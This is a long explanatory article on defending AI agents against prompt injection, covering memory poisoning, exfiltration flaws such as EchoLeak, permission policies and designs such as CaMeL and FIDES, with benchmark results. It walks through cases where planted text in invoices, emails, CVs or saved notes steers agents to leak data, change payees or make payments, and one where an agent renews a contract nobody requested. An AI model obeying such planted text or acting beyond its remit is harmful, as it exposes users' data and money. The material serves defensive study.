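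This path is hard to see partly because the text arrives in the user's own prompt box, so a system that labels text by channel would treat it as the user's request. The assistant then stores it as a preference, and the user has forgotten the button by the time the preference matters. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust comments that strangers post there.

Microsoft's figures count attempts, so they are good evidence that ordinary businesses will try to influence an assistant's memory, but they don't show how many recommendations those attempts changed. How well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its Copilot assistant.

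Saved instructions can leak data as well as promote products. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an earlier flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let text in an untrusted document or website plant instructions in the app's memory. Those instructions then made the app send all of the user's later conversations to an attacker's server.

Memory therefore belongs on both of the builder's lists, as a sink when the model writes to it and a source when the model reads from it. The label also has to stay with the saved text. In another scenario from Cai and colleagues, an agent stores a confidential forecast on day one and copies it into a report on day four. Software that keeps labels only during a session has no record by then of where the forecast came from.

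### A worked example: paying invoices

The same text can be harmless at one sink and harmful at another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, notes that a web page may be safe to summarise but unsafe if an instruction in it determines who receives an email.

Suppose a company uses a model to process 10,000 invoices a month, one in 1,000 invoices is hostile, and a hostile invoice steers the model 5% of the time. The company can expect 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.5 successful attacks a month. That number is the same regardless of which sink the model's output controls, but the harm from each attack depends on the sink.

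| What a successful attack controls | Loss per success | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| A summary that a clerk reads | £20 | £10 |
| A payment of £40,000 | £40,000 | £20,000 |
| A payment of up to £500, with separate authority needed above that | £500 | £250 |

The expected loss from the unrestricted payment is 2,000 times that from the summary, although the invoices and the model are the same. The £500 limit then cuts the loss by a factor of 80. To get the same reduction by making the model harder to steer, the company would have to lower the attack's success rate from 5% to 0.0625%, or one hostile invoice in 1,600. Given how existing defences perform against attackers who adapt, setting the limit is much easier.

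The average also doesn't show how much losses vary from month to month. With ten hostile invoices a month, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The company loses nothing in most months and £40,000 or more in the others. Two months in a row without a loss would happen about 36% of the time, so they are poor evidence that the system is safe.

The £250 figure assumes that the separate authority stops every hostile payment above £500 and that attackers don't adapt. The first assumption is unlikely to hold if the person responsible sees only the model's summary of the invoice, which the attacker has already influenced. As for the second, an attacker who learned of the limit could replace a single £40,000 invoice with eighty for £500 each. At a 5% success rate, four would get through on average, costing £2,000. A monthly limit for each supplier would prevent much of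 that loss.

A limit on amounts can also miss a payment's most important effect. OpenAI's August guide describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the agent can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be within the rules, but the renewal commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The builder should list new commitments as a separate sink, even though the agent makes them with the same payment tool.

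For the invoice system, the main paths might look like this:

| Source | Who can write to it | Sink it could reach | Harm, and whether staff can undo it | Where to cut or guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Anyone with the accounts department's address | Summary for a clerk | Wasted time; easy to correct | Accept the risk |
| Invoice | Anyone with the accounts department's address | Payment | Up to £40,000; hard to recover | Require separate authority above £500, using the original order |
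| Covering email | Anyone with the accounts department's address | Supplier's bank details | Later payments go to a fraudster; hard to recover | Give the model no means of changing them |
| Supplier's website | The supplier, or someone who has broken into the site | Outgoing messages and web requests | Leaked prices or account numbers; impossible to undo | Allow only addresses already on file |
| Notes saved from earlier invoices | Whoever wrote those invoices | Recommendation to approve | A clerk approves a bad invoice; hard to notice | Save no free text from invoices |

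A supplier's bank details deserve more protection than any single payment. Once an attacker changes them, every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account, including payments that a person has properly approved.

### Two shortcuts and what they leave out

A full analysis takes time, and many people connect tools to an assistant without doing one. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a quicker rule of thumb, which warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, find private data and send it out. Willison wrote the rule partly for users who mix tools from different makers, because no single maker can see or prevent the dangerous combination.

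Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft. According to the UT Austin slides, the task often requires one of them. If the job is to review a stranger's code, the agent has to read untrusted content, so the user should keep secrets out of its reach or turn off its network access.

By Willison's definition, the trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who gets a false invoice paid doesn't need any private data to leave the company. A CV-scoring model with no external connection lacks one of the three ingredients, so it would pass if someone used the trifecta as a general safety test, even though a candidate can still manipulate the score.

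Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers more kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

"Change state" includes making a payment or deleting a file. An agent that needs all three properties should not act without human approval or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant. The builder could let it read email only from trusted senders, which removes A, or run it in a test environment without private data, which removes B. To restrict C, the builder could let it send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

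The invoice system has all three properties, so the rule correctly calls for a check on its payments. It doesn't indicate how strong the check should be, because a £5 payment and a £40,000 payment both count as property C. Meta also acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

Memory also causes difficulty, because the rule counts properties within one session and treats a fresh context window, meaning an empty input to the model, as a new start. If the assistant loads a note it saved from a web page last week, the new session contains untrusted text even though the agent has read nothing from outside that day. A builder can fix this by counting such notes under A. One of Meta's examples, a coding agent that filters its data by author, suggests a way to do this.

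Meta says the rule targets the most severe consequences of prompt injection and doesn't cover lesser ones, such as misinformation in an agent's response. That ranking suits a chatbot better than a system whose response is the decision. A recruiter's model that reads CVs and applicants' private records and only displays a score has properties A and B but not C. It satisfies the rule, but hidden text in a CV can still determine who gets an interview.

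## Limiting what the model can read and do

A builder who has traced the paths from untrusted text to harmful outputs can close many of them by restricting the model's access. OWASP's *General controls*, part of the AI Exchange guide, calls this "least model privilege", which means minimising the actions a model can trigger and the data it can reach, in case someone manipulates it or it makes a mistake. The principle is decades old, but it is harder to apply to an assistant than to an ordinary program because the assistant's job changes with each request.

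OWASP again uses the example of a model that summarises a user's incoming email, this time with two limits. The model can open only messages the user could open, and it can read mail but not send any. OWASP wants these limits to stop a manipulated model from sending spam, putting misinformation in its summaries, or finding sensitive emails and passing them to the attacker. Read-only access stops the spam, but it can't keep misinformation out of the summaries, because the model writes them from text an attacker may have supplied. It stops the theft only if the model has no other way to send data out.

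### Tools and credentials

The builder starts by removing every tool the task doesn't need. An email summariser, for example, needs a function that fetches messages, but not one that deletes them or changes forwarding rules. OWASP applies the same principle to the computer the model runs on, where the builder can delete unused commands and restrict network access. If the model could otherwise run arbitrary code, OWASP suggests replacing that ability with a short list of specific operations or confining the code to a sandbox.

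Many assistants use MCP, a common standard, to connect to tools run by other companies. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) warns that a tool's definition may change after the user has approved it, and that the new version might steal data. Approval should therefore lapse when the tool changes.

Next, the builder sets up separate credentials for reading and writing. A credential is a key or token that software presents to another system to prove what it may do. If the summariser holds only a reading credential, the mail server will refuse to send a message for it, even if a developer later adds a sending function by mistake.

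### Whose rights the model uses

The assistant should carry out each action with the rights of the person it is serving, so that an employee can't use it to read the chief executive's mail. OWASP adds that when the output goes to other people, the recipients' rights matter too. A user may be entitled to read a confidential thread, but a summary of it should not go to colleagues who aren't entitled to read the thread.

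Limiting the model to the user's own permissions protects users from one another. It does much less against an outsider whose text reaches the model while it is working for the victim, because the model's requests still pass every check on the victim's permissions. If a finance director can open the payroll, the director's AI assistant can too, and so can anyone who steers the assistant. Microsoft therefore recommends finer-grained permissions than the user's own.

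The model should have no more rights than the user, and its task usually needs far fewer. Suppose a mailbox holds 40,000 messages, 60 of which have arrived since the last summary. If one of the new messages is from an attacker, a summariser with the user's full rights exposes all 40,000 to that attacker, while one that can open only the new messages exposes 60, or 0.15%. David C's rule, which lowers the model's privileges to those of the text's author, would restrict the model further.

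The server that holds the mail has to enforce these limits, because an injected instruction may override a limit written only in the system prompt. OWASP adds that requests should fail if the checking software is unavailable. The server must also verify the user's identity independently of the model, because if it accepted a name the model supplied, anyone who steered the model could choose whose mail to open.

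### Access that expires and shrinks

OWASP recommends limiting access to a particular task, period and set of resources, and ending it when the task finishes or the user cancels it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, an October 2026 paper, proposes measuring "authority-time", the amount of elevated access an agent has multiplied by how long it has that access. An agent that can make payments for two minutes has 1/240 of the authority-time of one that can make them for eight hours.

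Short-lived access helps most against stolen credentials and instructions that stay in memory and take effect later. It helps less against an ordinary injection, which reaches the model during the task, while the access is still valid.

Software can narrow the model's permissions as soon as untrusted content comes in. OWASP recommends withdrawing permission to write, to read sensitive data and to use tools that send anything out. This is a practical form of the falling integrity level in Biba's model. More elaborate versions rely on labels attached to the data.

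The order in which the assistant opens documents then matters. Suppose it has to compare a supplier's new email with a confidential contract. If it opens the email first, the software will block it from opening the contract. If it opens the contract first, it can finish the comparison, but the software must close every outgoing channel because the contract's contents are already in the model's input when the attacker's text arrives. If the assistant must also reply to the supplier, either order requires an exception. OWASP accepts this limitation and advises builders to check whether the task is still possible with the reduced permissions.

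### Limits on amounts and rates

An attacker can get around a cap on each action by repeating the action, as with the eighty £500 invoices that could replace one for £40,000. OWASP calls such sequences "salami-sliced" because each action is permitted and only the total breaks a rule. It recommends keeping a ledger of everything the agent has done in the session. Before each payment, the software adds the proposed amount to the running total and refuses the payment if the sum exceeds the session limit. If that limit is £2,000, the fifth £500 payment is refused.

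Patient attackers can spread the payments over several sessions, so the company would also want totals for each supplier and each month. Totals don't catch every forbidden result. If an agent is allowed to read a customer list and open web pages, an attacker can combine the two to leak the list. To catch that, the ledger has to record what kinds of action the agent has taken, and the policy has to name the forbidden combinations, which can only include those someone has thought of.

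Rate caps limit how much harm an attack can do before staff notice it. If an agent can send 20 messages an hour and the security team takes three hours to react, at most 60 messages go out. A cap helps little when a single message is enough to cause the harm.

### EchoLeak and the outgoing channel

The last step is to restrict where data can go. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security reported to Microsoft in January 2025, shows why this matters and how hard it is to do well. According to the case study by Reddy and Gujral, Copilot could read every email and file that its user could, and it could draw on an outsider's email when the user asked an ordinary question about work. The program that displayed its answers could also contact other servers without the user clicking anything.

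Each of these features was useful, but together they let an outsider's email make Copilot collect internal information and send it out of the company. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Copilot never exceeded its user's rights, so checking those rights would not have revealed a problem.

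Microsoft had restricted how data could leave Copilot. The software removed external links from answers, and the display could load content only from approved addresses. But the link filter didn't recognise every way of writing a link, and one approved Microsoft service fetched content from unapproved addresses. A builder who approves an address therefore also approves every address it forwards requests to.

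Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outsiders' emails apart from the company's own documents in the model's input, though they admit that Copilot might then ignore some relevant information. The alternative is to keep broad reading access and rely on blocking every outgoing channel, which has failed in Copilot. In *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Underhill (2026) reported another flaw in June 2026, which needed one click from the user. In December, Simonovich (2026) described three more in *ReLeak* that needed no clicks. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran. According to the documentation, the sandbox for that code blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed all three flaws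 between September and November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

A deterministic safeguard can fail if the code that implements it is flawed, and a complex product has many ways to send data. Microsoft lists a covert channel in which the attacker learns one bit by observing whether the model used a tool. Limiting what the model can read reduces what an attacker can take through a channel that defenders haven't found yet.

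A company may also miss leaks if it monitors only its own network. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that could take data from a connected Gmail account. The data left from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so the victim's employer might have seen nothing on its own network. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

### Checking the data as well as the destination

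OpenAI designed Safe Url to detect, before a request is sent, whether it contains information that ChatGPT learned in the conversation. A list of approved addresses doesn't check for this, because it treats all requests to an approved site alike. Requesting a news article is harmless, but a request to the same site that includes an employee's home address may reveal that address to whoever runs the site.

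OpenAI applies the check when its Atlas browser opens or bookmarks a page, and when Deep Research runs a search or follows a link. Small applications that ChatGPT builds for the user run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks for consent.

This approach suits an assistant that has to browse freely, since no one could list in advance every site it might need. However, Safe Url has to recognise private information in whatever form the model sends it, which is harder than comparing an address with a list. OpenAI's post gives no figures for how often it succeeds. Safe Url addresses information leaving, so it does not prevent a payment to the wrong account.

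### What permission policies achieve in tests

Researchers usually test permission policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated office tasks and plants an attacker's instructions in the data it reads. They count how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents software that checks every tool call against a written policy. The policy covers both the tool and the details of the call, known as arguments, such as a payment's recipient. A language model drafts the policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted, and may propose changes as the work goes on. In one example, a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice. The first policy only lets the agent search for that email, in which Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack. The model therefore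 proposes letting the agent read those messages and post to Slack.

Ordinary code then compares the old policy *P* with the new policy *P′*. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, a change takes effect automatically only when

A(*P′*) ⊆ A(*P*)

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Limiting Slack messages to Alice passes this test. Permission to email a stranger fails it, so the change needs approval even if an injected instruction has fooled the model that proposed it. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

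With GPT-4o as the agent, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Task completion stayed about the same. The protection came mostly from the model writing sensible policies. The formal guarantee doesn't explain these results, because Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion to imitate a careless user. The first policy alone cut successful AgentDojo attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded.

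*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that an attacker's text may cause Progent's updates to relax its rules, and that Progent doesn't cover attacks on the model's written output. Progent would therefore not block a misleading summary or a manipulated CV score.

In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) tested a simpler policy with stricter enforcement. The agent ran in its own compartment on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Researchers have mathematically proved seL4's isolation for certain configurations, but the prototype didn't use one of them. The kernel let the agent call only the functions its task needed, but did not restrict the arguments it passed to them. Across 249 cases, each run three times, the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini fell from 48% to 7%. The kernel blocked all 2,095 calls that the misled model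 attempted to forbidden functions.

Without an attack, task completion fell from 68% to 58%. Alhindi reports that this drop was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily have missed a real loss. The attack figure is also a best case, because Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's solution. A builder who sets permissions before knowing the task would have to grant more.

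Every attack that still succeeded used only functions the task needed. In about half of them, the agent had permission to pay a bill and paid the attacker instead. Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases without the limits and in 67 with them, so the limits stopped about three quarters of attacks even when the attacker fully controlled the agent.

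### The access a policy leaves open

A low attack rate can mean that the policy was tight, or that the model never tried the calls the policy would have allowed. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, separated the two by asking each defence directly about calls that the agent hadn't made. From AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks they generated 10,471 tests, most of them calls that the task didn't need. They weighted each unneeded call by how much harm it could do, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. A defence's score is

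share left open = weight of unneeded calls it allows ÷ weight of all unneeded calls offered

Suppose the only unneeded calls are a balance check, with weight 1, and a payment to a stranger, with weight 27. A defence that blocks the balance check but allows the payment scores 27/28, or 96%, while one that does the reverse scores 1/28, or 4%.

The table gives results for four of the five defences tested, all with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the policies or judging the calls. For comparison, the first row shows results for a plain list of the tools each task needs.

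| Defence | Share left open | Planted attacks it would permit | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of needed tools, any arguments | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | Not run |
| Progent: written rules on tools and arguments | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% and 87.6% |
| Permission Assistant: a model predicts each decision | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% and 74.2% |
| AC4A: a policy written once for each task | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% and 50.5% |
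| Claude Code's Auto mode: a model judges each call | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4% and 89.0% |

One task shows how this access stays open. A landlord's notice says that the rent will rise by 100, and the user asks the agent to raise the monthly payment from 1,100 to 1,200. The attacker has added an instruction to the same notice to change a different scheduled payment. Both changes use the same tool, so a list of allowed tools can't block one without blocking the other. Progent's rules also cover a tool's arguments, but on this task they would still have let the agent set the rent to 0 or 0.01.

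Progent and AC4A left nearly the same share open, but agents completed far more tasks under Progent, so builders can't judge how tight a policy is by how much work it disrupts. Sharma and colleagues also used the benchmark's answers to write an ideal policy. It left 0.2% open and allowed 91% of the calls that tasks needed. No real system has the answers in advance, but the gap suggests that much of the excess access serves no purpose. The scores depend on the chosen weights, and AgentDojo's own checks confirmed only 27% of the test labels. The other labels depend on the rules Sharma and colleagues used to generate them.

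### Why users loosen tight permissions

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) used recorded AgentDojo runs to test lists of permitted tools based on the user's request. The lists removed about 93% of successful attacks, but at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the list left out. At a 15% rate, if those tasks arrived at random, someone who gave the agent five harmless tasks a day would run into a missing tool on about 56% of days (1 − 0.85⁵).

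People respond to such refusals by granting more. OWASP observes that users have little reason to restrict an agent, since working out the right permissions takes time and a mistake makes the task fail. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the five commercial agents it reviewed rely heavily on asking the user, and cautioned that tired users ignore warnings or grant too much. Permissions set in advance don't always fit a later situation, according to work cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When they don't, the user adds an exception. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* notes that individually reasonable additions can add up to far too much access, so someone has to review the whole set periodically.

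According to OWASP, giving a single agent every permission is convenient but dangerous, while using a separate agent for each kind of task is safer but takes more work and fails more often. As a compromise, it suggests separate agents at least for permissions that could do severe harm, such as running commands, so that the everyday agent can be fairly permissive without them. OWASP warns that people choosing an agent for a job may pick one with too many permissions because they are poorly informed or put flexibility ahead of security. Where that is likely, it recommends software that sets permissions based on the task's purpose. When one agent hands work to another, the second should receive no more access than the first had.

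Separate agents can still pass an attacker's text to one another. Alhindi built a team of five agents to handle a firm's invoices. One could only read suppliers' emails, another checked invoices against orders, a third approved payments and a fourth made them. The fifth coordinated the work and kept the bank's list of payees. Each agent satisfied Meta's Rule of Two on its own, but the team had all three properties.

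Alhindi then sent the team an email with a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 23 of 40 runs, the agents passed the note along to the coordinator, and in 7 of those the coordinator changed the account. No payment went to the new account during the test, because the agents had approved each invoice with the old account details, but the next payment would have.

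Alhindi fixed this by replacing the email agent with an ordinary program that extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. The experiment covered one team, one email and one small model, so the rates may differ in other systems. The fix works because paying an invoice requires only a few fixed fields. An email summariser has to read the whole message, so its builder must instead keep private data and the power to act away from any agent the message can reach.

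## Enforcing source-to-sink rules in software

When an assistant has to read strangers' messages in full, its builder can split the work between two models so that the one choosing actions never sees the messages. Ordinary software carries data between them and checks each action against fixed rules. This design can give a narrow but firm guarantee that text in a document cannot add an action to the plan the system made from the user's request.

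### One model plans and another reads

Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the "dual LLM" design. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, so an instruction in an email can make it write something misleading but can't make it take any action.

The planner still needs to use what the quarantined model finds. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes how an ordinary program, the orchestrator, makes this possible. If the planner needs an email address from a stranger's message, the quarantined model finds the address and the orchestrator stores it under a name such as $VAR. The planner can then ask to send a message to $VAR without seeing the address, and the orchestrator fills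 it in when it calls the email tool.

An injection in that message can't add an action, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so that the planned message goes to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a related case in which injected text makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. Dividing the work protects only the choice of actions, so the values those actions use need separate protection.

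### CaMeL turns the request into a program

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds that protection by labelling every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design and gives a short example program in which the assistant finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and tells him that a meeting is at 3pm.

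1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the channel's messages, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends Bob the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and labels them with their sources (where they came from) and their readers (who may see them).
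3. The interpreter passes the messages to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The interpreter stores the address in a variable, with a label showing that it came from the channel.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs the policy for the sending tool. A policy is a short function that examines the tool's arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

If the policy requires a trusted recipient, it denies this call even when the address is Bob's, because anyone who can post in the channel could have supplied it. To avoid this, the user could type the address into the request, or the company could have the program use a staff directory that outsiders can't edit.

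### FIDES tracks what the planner has read

FIDES, the Microsoft system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also uses a quarantined model, but its planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. The plan can therefore adapt to results, but a result could also steer it. To control that risk, FIDES keeps a label for the planner's context, meaning everything the planner has read so far.

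The integrity part of a label is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). A result is only as trusted as its least trusted input:

T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining two labels, like ⊕ in Denning's model. The confidentiality part lists the people who may read an item, and only people who may read every input may read the result:

readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

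Microsoft's undated post *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with some unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't authorised to see those figures. The permitted readers of a reply that draws on both emails are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval.

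A policy uses these labels to decide whether a tool call may run. Let ℓ be the label of the context in which the planner chose the call, and let ℓ₁ to ℓₙ be the labels of the call's arguments. The strictest rule allows a consequential action only if

ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

A single untrusted argument blocks the call. This rule would stop an assistant from ever forwarding a stranger's words, so a builder can choose a looser rule for messages that requires the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but not the text. A separate confidentiality rule allows data *d* to go to recipients *R* only if all of them are permitted to read it (*R* ⊆ readers(*d*)).

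These rules would block most work if the planner read emails directly, because the first one would make its context untrusted. FIDES therefore hides any result that would lower the context's label. It stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the top three emails, to go to a named person on Slack. Under the looser rule for messages, the task runs as follows:

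| Step | Label of the planner's context | Label of the data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch three emails | T | Emails: U | FIDES stores them as variable A |
| Ask the quarantined model to summarise A | T | Summary: U | FIDES stores it as variable B |
| Send B to the named person | T | Recipient: T; text: U | The policy allows the call |

If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to an attacker, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything. The email also can't change the recipient, which came from the user's request. If the planner had opened variable A, its context would have become U and the policy would have blocked the last step. The email can still make the quarantined model write an empty or false summary, which this policy would let through.

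Some tasks require the planner to know what a document says. For example, a user may ask the assistant to create a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. The planner can ask the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer, and constrained decoding prevents the model from producing anything else. A yes or no can't contain an instruction, so the planner can safely read it. The quarantined model then extracts the date and the participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

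FIDES records the type of each answer in its label. A yes-or-no answer can carry less information than a choice from a list, and free text can carry an unlimited amount, so a policy can accept yes-or-no answers and reject free text. If the planner reads *k* yes-or-no answers, a document can send it down at most 2ᵏ different routes. Three answers give at most eight routes, which a builder could check one by one. The document's content still determines which of those routes the planner takes. Anyone who can email the user can put a meeting in the calendar by asking for one, and the builder has to decide whether that much influence is acceptable.

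### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns for building agents, which limit the input's influence in different ways. CaMeL uses the code-then-execute pattern.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions | The results of an action never return to the model | The builder has to foresee every useful request |
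| Plan-then-execute: the model lists its steps before reading any data | Tool results can't add or replace steps | The agent can't choose a step based on what it finds |
| Map-reduce: a separate model call reads each document, and a later step combines the answers | One document can't affect how the system reads another | The task must divide by document, and the answers must fit a fixed format |
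| Dual LLM: one model plans and another reads | The planner can't read untrusted text, and the reader can't use tools | The planner works without seeing the content |
| Code-then-execute: the model writes a program, which then runs on the data | The data can't add steps to the program | The model must write working code for data it hasn't seen |
| Context minimisation: software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Text in the request can't influence the wording of the answer | The answer can't reflect details that only the request contained |

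Context minimisation deals with a hostile or careless user rather than a hostile document. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount, the software turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's message from the context before the model writes the reply.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications and show how limited the protection from some of the patterns is. A file assistant that has committed to two harmless commands, one to find files and one to move them, could still follow an injected instruction to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive, because its plan fixes the commands but not their arguments. The safest design they consider for a coding agent shows it only a formal description of outside code, with limits such as 30 characters for a function's name. An injection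 is unlikely to get through, but the agent also loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

They recommend combining patterns and building agents for specific applications. They think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees as long as it depends on the current class of language models.

### What the benchmarks measured

The FIDES researchers tested their system on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 injections succeeded. With hidden variables but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and following the instructions inside. With policy checks, none succeeded, even against a plain agent that had labels but no hidden variables. The checks therefore provided the security, while hiding data let the agent do more work under them.

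| AgentDojo suite | Tasks completed, no defence | Plain agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks | Tasks whose next step depends on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The average across the four suites is 84% with no defence, 42% for the plain agent with checks and 50% for FIDES. Travel is the exception because its policies allow many tools to run on untrusted content as long as no private data leaks. Hiding the content therefore made the work harder and prevented few blocks. With o1, a model trained to reason before answering, FIDES's average lead over the plain agent grew from 8 points to 16.

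Two features of this test make the security result look better than a real deployment might achieve. The researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, whereas a real builder has to guess where attackers will write. They also counted an attack as successful only if it broke a policy. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with checks, but the researchers ruled out all three by hand. One reason they give for such corrections is that some attacks changed text without changing the agent's actions, but those changes could matter a great deal to someone relying on the text.

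CaMeL also fails many tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49 of 97 tasks. Policies caused only some of the failures. In 22 tasks, the program didn't do what the user wanted. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. These tests used different models and policies, so their results can't be used to rank CaMeL against FIDES.

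### What has improved since

The original FIDES planner isn't given the policies it has to satisfy, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and have its next action blocked as a result. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planner the labels and policies that apply. Before opening a variable, the planner must justify doing so and list the actions it plans to take afterwards.

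Kolluri and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking a person to approve anything. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action finished 24.3%. Adding labels and policy checks raised this to 35.5%. FIDES reached 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. With o4-mini and approvals allowed, Prudentia needed roughly one approval for every four completed tasks, while FIDES needed one for every two. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%).

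On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, Prudentia stopped every attack without requiring any approvals. Without the defence, attackers diverted the agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. But the user's only tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither required the planner to read the untrusted text. The result confirms that the method works well for such tasks, but it is little evidence of how well it works for harder ones.

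Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes data to another. They connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, and the applicant database contained an injected instruction. The first two agents treated the database's contents as data. But the coordinator then put the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The forged note in Alhindi's invoice team spread in much the same way.

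Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so a planner never reads another agent's untrusted data. In tests on five models, with 949 attacked runs for each, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

These restrictions also reduce task completion less for stronger models. CaMeL's planner must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, which requires skill and an exact description of the output's format. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents, individual CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion for those two models by less than one further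 point.

The same two models gained little measurable security from CaMeL. Without it, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as general immunity, because the benchmark's attacks may be weak and adaptive attackers in large trials have beaten every frontier model tested. For the newest models, the case for using CaMeL despite its drawbacks therefore depends more on the threat from adaptive attackers than on AgentDojo scores.

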